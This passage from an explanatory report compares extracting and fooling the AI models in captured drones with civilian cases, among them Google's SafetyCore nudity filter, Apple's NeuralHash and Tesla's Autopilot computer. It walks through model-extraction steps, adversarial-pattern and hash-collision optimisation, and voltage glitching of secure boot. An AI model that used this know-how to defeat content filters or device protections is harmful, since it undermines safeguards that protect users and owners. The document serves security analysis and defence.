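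Changing more of the recipe should help more, although in the same test even an attacker who had to guess both the architecture and the data did only moderately worse. Other experiments, on harder tasks, found larger gaps. The patterns on uncrewed boats did much worse against a transformer than against the networks they were made for, and FlyTrap's cascade patterns rarely worked on trackers that the researchers hadn't used to make them. An owner who wants an attack to stop working should therefore switch to a different family of network, even though it takes work to convert it for the drone's chip and make it fast enough.

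An owner who has seen the countermeasure can respond more directly by adding images of it to the training data. This almost completely restored the performance of RAND's radar detector after small metal reflectors had confused it. But someone first has to notice why the drones are missing their targets. A pilot watching the video sees the pattern at once, but a drone that sends no video back gives its owner little evidence.

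An owner can also fly two models at the same time, each on half of the drones. The opponent then has to capture both and find a pattern that fools both, or accept that the pattern will fail against half of the drones. This doubles the work of testing, but it doesn't depend on the owner acting faster than the opponent.

### Whether a cheap drone deserves protection

It is easy to argue against protecting an expendable drone, because its owner expects to lose it, its parts are sold openly, and protection adds weight and labour that reduce its range and the number that can be built. GAO found two decades ago that programme managers treated anti-tamper protection as an added requirement that affected cost and schedule, particularly when a programme was already well along. Similarly, Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, notes that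 Anduril designed the Dive-LD to be risked in contested waters. Sandboxx, a military news site, describes it as a way to deliver proven capabilities in large numbers, without the latest technology.

Losing one drone to capture can cost an army more than the drone's price, because every drone runs the same model. For example, an army might launch 1,000 drones a month at $2,000 each. The figures here are invented but plausible. If a countermeasure built from one captured model makes a tenth of the drones miss, the army wastes $200,000 a month, a hundred times the price of the drone it lost. Protection that costs $20 a drone comes to $20,000 a month and pays for itself if it prevents a tenth of that waste.

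Hardware protection looks less worthwhile after accounting for what opponents can do without the model. In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern on the roof caused most of the drop in the detector's performance, and the computed pattern added about a quarter of the total. If only a quarter of the waste depends on having the captured model, protection can save at most $50,000 a month and has to work 40 percent of the time to cover its cost. On those figures, hardware protection is a close call. Measures that cost almost nothing per drone are clearly worth having, such as deleting the readable copy and encrypting the drive, a step the Molniya's developers skipped.

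If several weapons share a model or the data behind it, capturing a cheap drone can reveal how a much more expensive one sees. The Pentagon has had this problem with other technology. Government Executive's *Defense urged to take steps to prevent systems tampering* (2008) reports the auditors' finding that one programme could protect a technology while another left it unprotected. An opponent then only needs to capture the unprotected version. An owner who can't afford to protect the cheap drone could give it a separately trained model, so that losing the drone exposes nothing else.

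### What American rules require

The Department of Defense's anti-tamper directive, as amended in December 2020, leaves this judgement to each weapons programme. It covers "critical program information", meaning the secrets whose loss would do the most harm, and calls for "cost-effective" and "risk-based" protection. The level of protection depends on the consequence of a compromise and the weapon's expected exposure. For a cheap attack drone, exposure is close to certain, so the level depends on the consequence.

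Each programme writes a plan that lists its critical information, the protections it has chosen, and how it will evaluate them and manage cryptographic keys. People outside the programme test the protections. The Air Force compares plans across the department so that one programme doesn't expose what another protects, and the National Security Agency confirms that the encryption is as strong as the other protections. The directive doesn't mention AI. A programme can protect a detector's weights under it if it regards them as critical, but doesn't have to if it regards them as an ordinary software file.

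The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which sets yearly defence policy, became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to put in place a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address threats including model tampering and model extraction. A report on the department's existing practices was due on 31 August 2026.

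*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and expressly includes model weights among the things to protect. It lists theft, unintended exposure and tampering as risks. The lawyer Ferraro explains in *CMMC for AI* that the Pentagon must write the framework into its procurement rules and its certification scheme for contractors. The Secretary must also weigh the benefit of security against the drawback of slowing AI development. The Congressional Research Service's summary (2026) places the risk of counterfeit parts under section 1512, but the law has it in section 1513.

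Neither section mentions a weapon that falls into enemy hands. Section 1513 imposes duties on companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so it mainly concerns offices and data centres. It also gives priority to the most capable AI systems, which do not include a detector with three million weights. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the fiscal 2027 law would add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If captured weapons counted as incidents, the Pentagon would have one place to record which models it has lost and which other weapons still run them.

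## How this compares with what civilian attackers can get

American lawmakers wrote the new AI security rules mainly for models in data centres, where outsiders have no copy to take apart. An enemy who captures a weapon has a copy of its model, whereas attackers on civilian chatbots usually see only the answers. But civilian attackers can also get copies of published models and of most models inside phone apps. Cars and shop-bought drones are harder to classify.

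### Chatbots and downloadable models

A chatbot company keeps its model on its own servers, which do the computing, while the user's phone collects the input, sends a request and displays the answer (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, in *SoK*, a review of the security of AI on phones). *THEMIS* (2025) notes that most research on stealing models concerns this arrangement, in which attackers try to infer a model's properties from its replies.

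An attacker with an account can test a company's model much as a team can test a captured drone, but the company sees every query. It can log the queries, close an account that sends thousands of strange ones, and change the model overnight for all its users. The attacker can open new accounts, but that takes time and money. The team with the drone can run as many queries as it likes without the owner learning of it. To get the weights of a model that runs only on the company's servers, an attacker has to break into the company or recruit an insider.

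Other developers put their weights online for anyone to download. Google's Gemma 4 family, for example, includes two small versions meant for phones. Downloading such a model gives immediate white-box access, and the only expense is a computer that can run it. The developer can't see what the downloader does with the model or take the file back, and releasing a corrected version doesn't disable the old copies.

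YOLOv5, the detector that Beskrestnov thinks the Molniya drones use, is also public. Phone app developers often retrain a public model too, instead of building their own, so an attacker who identifies the public model can build a model that closely resembles the app's. Huang and colleagues report that one such attack fooled 38 of the 53 Android apps it was tried on.

### Models inside phone apps

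An app that recognises images without an internet connection carries its model to every user. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from the Chinese and American markets and found that 41 percent of those with a model on the phone left it unprotected. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the researchers could still extract models from 66 percent of the protected ones. Together, these figures mean that they could get at the models of about four apps in five:

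$$0.41 + 0.59 \times 0.66 \approx 0.80.$$

That study is old, but a later tool, DeMistify, did about as well. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that DeMistify let researchers run the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps in their own scripts.

Finding an unprotected model in a phone app takes little more than a file search, because the common formats have recognisable names and markers. If the developer has encrypted the file, the app must decrypt it before use, so the phone's owner can take full control of the phone, intercept the function that loads the model, and copy the decrypted version from memory. The same method should work on a captured weapon that stores its decryption key on board, if the opponent can run their own programs on its computer.

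Huang and colleagues nevertheless call model theft "far from trivial", because some developers use their own encryption and their own software for running the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* adds that methods which copy a model from memory or through side channels often fail outside the laboratory. These judgements are compatible with the high success rates, because an attacker who will accept any model can skip the difficult apps. An army with a captured drone wants a particular model, so it has to deal with whatever protects it.

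Compiling a model protects it less than encrypting it does. Huang and colleagues describe a tool that takes programs compiled with TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, and rebuilds a model that can be trained again. Nvidia's TensorRT files have a different format, so the tool wouldn't open one from a Jetson. But it shows that engineers can reverse this kind of compilation, so a captor who finds a compiled file on a drone has reason to try.

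#### Google's nudity filter

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) started with a phone and developed a working attack on SafetyCore, a Google service for Android that checks pictures for nudity on the phone itself. When it finds any, the Google Messages app blurs the picture and shows a warning.

The researchers, who work for the French company Skyld AI, found the model by searching the service's files for "TFL3", the four characters that mark Google's TensorFlow Lite format. This file could only run the network forwards, and its weights were 8-bit integers. They used a public tool to convert it to PyTorch, the usual software for computing gradients. The file stores a scale $s$ and an offset $z$ for turning each integer $w_q$ back into an approximate weight:

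$$w \approx s\,(w_q - z).$$

With a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 3, a stored value of 40 converts back to 0.74, which is within 0.01 of the original weight. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the converted model and the original. Rounding therefore gives a model very little protection once someone has the file.

The researchers still had to work out what the model did. Its input had the shape of a colour picture 224 pixels square, and some of its four outputs rose above 0.5 when they fed in explicit pictures. They then used the repeated gradient steps described earlier to change harmless pictures slightly, and Google Messages blurred three of them as possible nudity. They say hiding explicit pictures from the filter works the same way, but for ethical reasons they didn't show it.

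Google ships the same model to all Android phones, so an attack worked out on one handset should work on the others, just as one captured drone exposes the rest of its fleet. But the attackers had an easier task than someone painting a truck to fool a drone. They controlled every pixel, resized the pictures to the model's exact input size, and saved them without compression, which would have removed some of the changes. They also tried to reconstruct training pictures from the weights and failed, which is mildly reassuring for an army worried about its training data.

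### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos that users upload to iCloud. Its NeuralHash network would run on the user's device and turn each photo into a short fingerprint, or hash, to be compared with a list. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) reports that on 18 August someone using the name AsuharietYgvar published what they said was a working copy, and that within hours someone else claimed to have made two different images with the same hash. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that the code had been among hidden functions in iOS 14.3. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version.

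Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and rebuilt it in PyTorch (*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, 2021). They compared the rebuilt network's hashes with those from a separately extracted copy on 100,000 pictures, and one of the 9.6 million bits differed. Nobody has published a comparable check for a model from a captured weapon.

NeuralHash has 1.8 million weights, fewer than the racing drone's detector. It reduces a picture to 128 numbers, and a fixed table of multipliers turns those into 96 numbers $y_i$. Each gives one bit of the hash, 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. To force a match with a chosen hash, Struppek and colleagues minimised

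$$L = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}\max(0,\,-y_i t_i),$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if the wanted bit is 1, and −1 if the wanted bit is 0. Take a hash of only three bits, with values 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 and a wanted hash of 1, 1, 0. The first bit is already right and adds nothing. The other two are wrong and add 0.3 and 0.5, so the loss is about 0.27. The gradient shows which pixels to change to push those two values across zero. When all the bits are right, the loss is zero. A further term in the calculation kept the picture close to the original.

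This worked for about 91 percent of 10,000 photographs, after 1,190 steps on average. For each photograph, the researchers aimed at the nearest of some 20,000 hashes made from pictures of dogs. An attacker who needed one particular hash would usually start farther from the target.

Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the first collision was unsurprising and changed little. Apple's design supports this view for false matches. According to Apple's threat review (2021), an account would need about 30 matches before Apple's servers could decrypt anything. A second, independent hash on the servers would then check the pictures, and human reviewers would look at those that passed. The attackers had white-box access to the hash on the device but not to the one on the servers.

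That protection doesn't cover misses, because a picture that NeuralHash fails to match never reaches the second hash or a reviewer. Struppek and colleagues found that flipping a picture horizontally, a change that requires no access to the model, was enough to avoid detection in most cases. Someone hiding a vehicle from a drone also wants a miss, and a second check that runs only after the detector has found something wouldn't prevent it. The second model would have to search every frame itself, and on a weapon without a data link, it would have to be on board, where it could be captured too.

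Apple also had a reason to let outsiders inspect its code, while a weapon's owner has no such reason. Apple had promised that the system would compare photos only with the list of known images, and it cited researchers' ability to check the software on their own devices to support that promise.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

Tesla protects its driver-assistance software much better than most app developers protect their models, but researchers at the Technical University of Berlin broke into it with voltage glitching, the technique that had worked on Nvidia's older Tegra chips. They presented the attack at the Chaos Computer Club's congress on 27 December 2023. Their summary, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), reports that they gained full control of the computer and could copy code and user data. They also extracted a key, unique to each computer, that Autopilot uses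 to identify itself to Tesla's servers. Notebookcheck put the cost of their tools at 600 euros.

The team later attacked the next version of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. *Glitching AP4* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues) describes how the computer starts up. A small security processor reads a certificate from a memory chip on the board, computes its checksum and compares it with one stored permanently inside the processor. If they match, the processor accepts any software signed under that certificate. The team put its own certificate on the memory chip, which should have made the comparison fail, and then briefly cut the processor's supply voltage during the check.

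Out of 60,083 attempts, 292 succeeded. At about 33 attempts a second, the whole run took half an hour, with a success roughly every six seconds. These figures come from only one chip. The attack was mostly the same as on the previous computer, with no new countermeasures found.

Full control didn't directly give them the weights. The car downloads these from Tesla in encrypted form, and once decrypted they never leave the secure memory of the chip's neural-network unit. But a small processor first decrypts the key to the weights and holds it in ordinary memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key and the car's identity key among the things they can extract. Their presentation doesn't include decrypted weights or an attack computed from them, so white-box access to Tesla's model is likely but not demonstrated.

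Tesla hid the weights well but handled the key to them less carefully. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping keys in special slots where software can use them but never read them, and a weapon's maker could do the same. Tesla protects the chip's own root key this way, and the attack doesn't seem to have exposed it.

Tesla can respond in ways that a captured drone's owner can't. Its cars keep contacting its servers, so the company can reject the key of a car it suspects and stop sending it new weights. It can't repair the hardware flaw in computers already on the road, but it can change the next generation. Kühnapfel and colleagues expect it to do so, and warn that the "window for 3rd party analysis is closing".

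### The DJI review of 2026

Consumer drones seem to be the closest civilian equivalent of a captured weapon. US law required a security review of the Chinese drone maker DJI by December 2025, but the authorities hadn't started one by then. Before the deadline, DJI asked the American security firm OnDefend to examine two of its drones, according to Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI* (2026). DJI says it commissioned the work, but the published documents don't give the price or payment terms.

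OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) covers two units each of the Air 3S, a consumer drone, and the Matrice 4E, a model for businesses. The firm bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the others from a dealer's stock. Between October 2025 and March 2026, its testers intercepted network traffic, searched for hidden radio transmissions, took the drones apart and tried to break into the controllers. They found ten risks, all rated low, and recorded 13 observations. None of their attempts to remove the controllers' restrictions succeeded.

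These results provide little evidence about whether someone could copy a model from the drone. OnDefend looked for secret transmissions to China, hidden back doors and ways to hijack the aircraft, and describes no attempt to read the aircraft's memory chips or extract the neural network it uses to follow a person. Breaking into the controller, which the pilot holds, is also a different task from copying a model from the aircraft.

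sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) is harsher, and treats the review as one of a series of narrow tests that DJI presents as a general guarantee. It points out that such tests cover one software version for a limited time, and that DJI fixed some faults while the testers were still at work. OnDefend openly reports one of these, a default Wi-Fi password, so the company wasn't hiding it. The article is more useful for what it recalls from an earlier review. In 2020 the consulting firm Booz Allen found that the DJI drones it tested didn't encrypt stored data and offered no way to erase it remotely. DJI now documents a protected area in the processor and a start-up process that accepts only approved software. sUAS News accepts that these are real, but nobody has published a test of whether they keep the model in.

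Someone who buys a DJI drone can therefore bench-test it. FlyTrap's umbrella pattern brought down drones whose software the researchers had never seen, which shows that such testing can be enough for an attack. It is unknown whether a buyer can also get white-box access.

### What each attacker holds

The table compares the civilian systems with a captured weapon. Costs leave out the attacker's own time, which for cars is the larger part.

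| System | Access | Cost to the attacker | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a company's servers | Queries only | An account and the price of each query | Watch every query, close accounts, change the model for everyone |
| Model with published weights | White-box | A download and a suitable computer | Publish a better version; the old copies stay in use |
| Model in a phone app | Bench testing, usually readable files, often white-box | A phone and mostly free software | Update the app, but not watch someone who works offline |
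| Driver-assistance computer | Bench testing and readable files; weights probably within reach | A car or its computer, and about 600 euros of tools | Reject the car's key, withhold new weights, fix the next hardware |
| Shop-bought drone | Bench testing; files and weights not demonstrated | The price of a drone | Update the software if the buyer allows it |
| Captured weapon | Anything from a burnt board to white-box access | Recovery and analysis | Change the model on the next batch |

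### Whether captured weapons are different

One reason to treat weapons as special is that their owner can't avoid handing them over. Apple could have kept NeuralHash on its servers, though that would have weakened its privacy promises, and an app developer can do the same with a model. An army whose enemy jams its radio links has to put the model on the drone. It also can't recall or update the drones it loses, whereas Google could replace SafetyCore's model on phones around the world.

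This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can also keep an extracted phone model permanently. Google's update would protect the phones but leave the attacker's copy unchanged. An army can also protect its remaining drones by changing the model on them, so the main difference is how quickly Google and the army can update their other devices.

A state's budget gives it less of an advantage than one might expect. Three people with cheap tools defeated Tesla's start-up check, and an anonymous internet user published Apple's NeuralHash model. A state laboratory has an advantage with systems that resist such methods, but no one has shown that even a large budget is enough to extract a whole detector through side channels. States can also buy phones and cars, so any advantage from their resources applies to civilian products as well as weapons.

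Secrecy is a better reason to think weapons are different. Apple learned that someone had its model because that person posted it online, and the Berlin researchers gave public talks. Academics gain from publishing, though a criminal trying to defeat a filter wouldn't. An army that extracts a model from a captured weapon has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the owner may not find out until its drones start missing their targets.

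White-box access is also more useful to an enemy army than to most phone hackers, even if both have the same files. Huang and colleagues consider many attacks on phone models impractical because the user decides what the camera or the app sees, and an attacker has to get a doctored picture into that process. SafetyCore is an exception, since anyone can send a message. A weapon's camera points at the enemy's own vehicles and buildings, which the enemy can paint and cover as it likes.

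However, captured hardware is often damaged, while a civilian attacker can buy a working unit, practise on a second, and order a third after ruining both. The Berlin team removed parts from Tesla's board before its attack worked. To use invented figures, if a laboratory ruins two boards before succeeding on the third, and one recovered weapon in ten still starts up, the laboratory needs about thirty wrecks of the same type. The kind of weapon therefore matters a great deal. Troops facing a cheap drone that arrives every day can collect that many, but Iran had only one RQ-170.

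A buyer may also have documentation, a warranty and other owners to ask, while the captor of a weapon starts with unlabelled parts and possibly an explosive inside. If the weapon runs on an ordinary Jetson, though, the captor can buy more of them to practise on, which removes much of the buyer's advantage. The extra Jetsons don't help with a key that exists only in the captured chip.

Civilian attackers rarely get white-box access to models that stay on a company's servers, including the best-known chatbots. They can often get it for models with published weights and for most phone apps, where it is easier to get than from a typical captured wreck. Attackers can already get readable files from Tesla's computer, and probably the weights. Too little has been published about consumer drones to say how often attackers get such access to them. The best publicly documented extractions of a model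 from a device in use come from a Mac and an Android phone, and no comparable extraction from a captured weapon has been made public yet.
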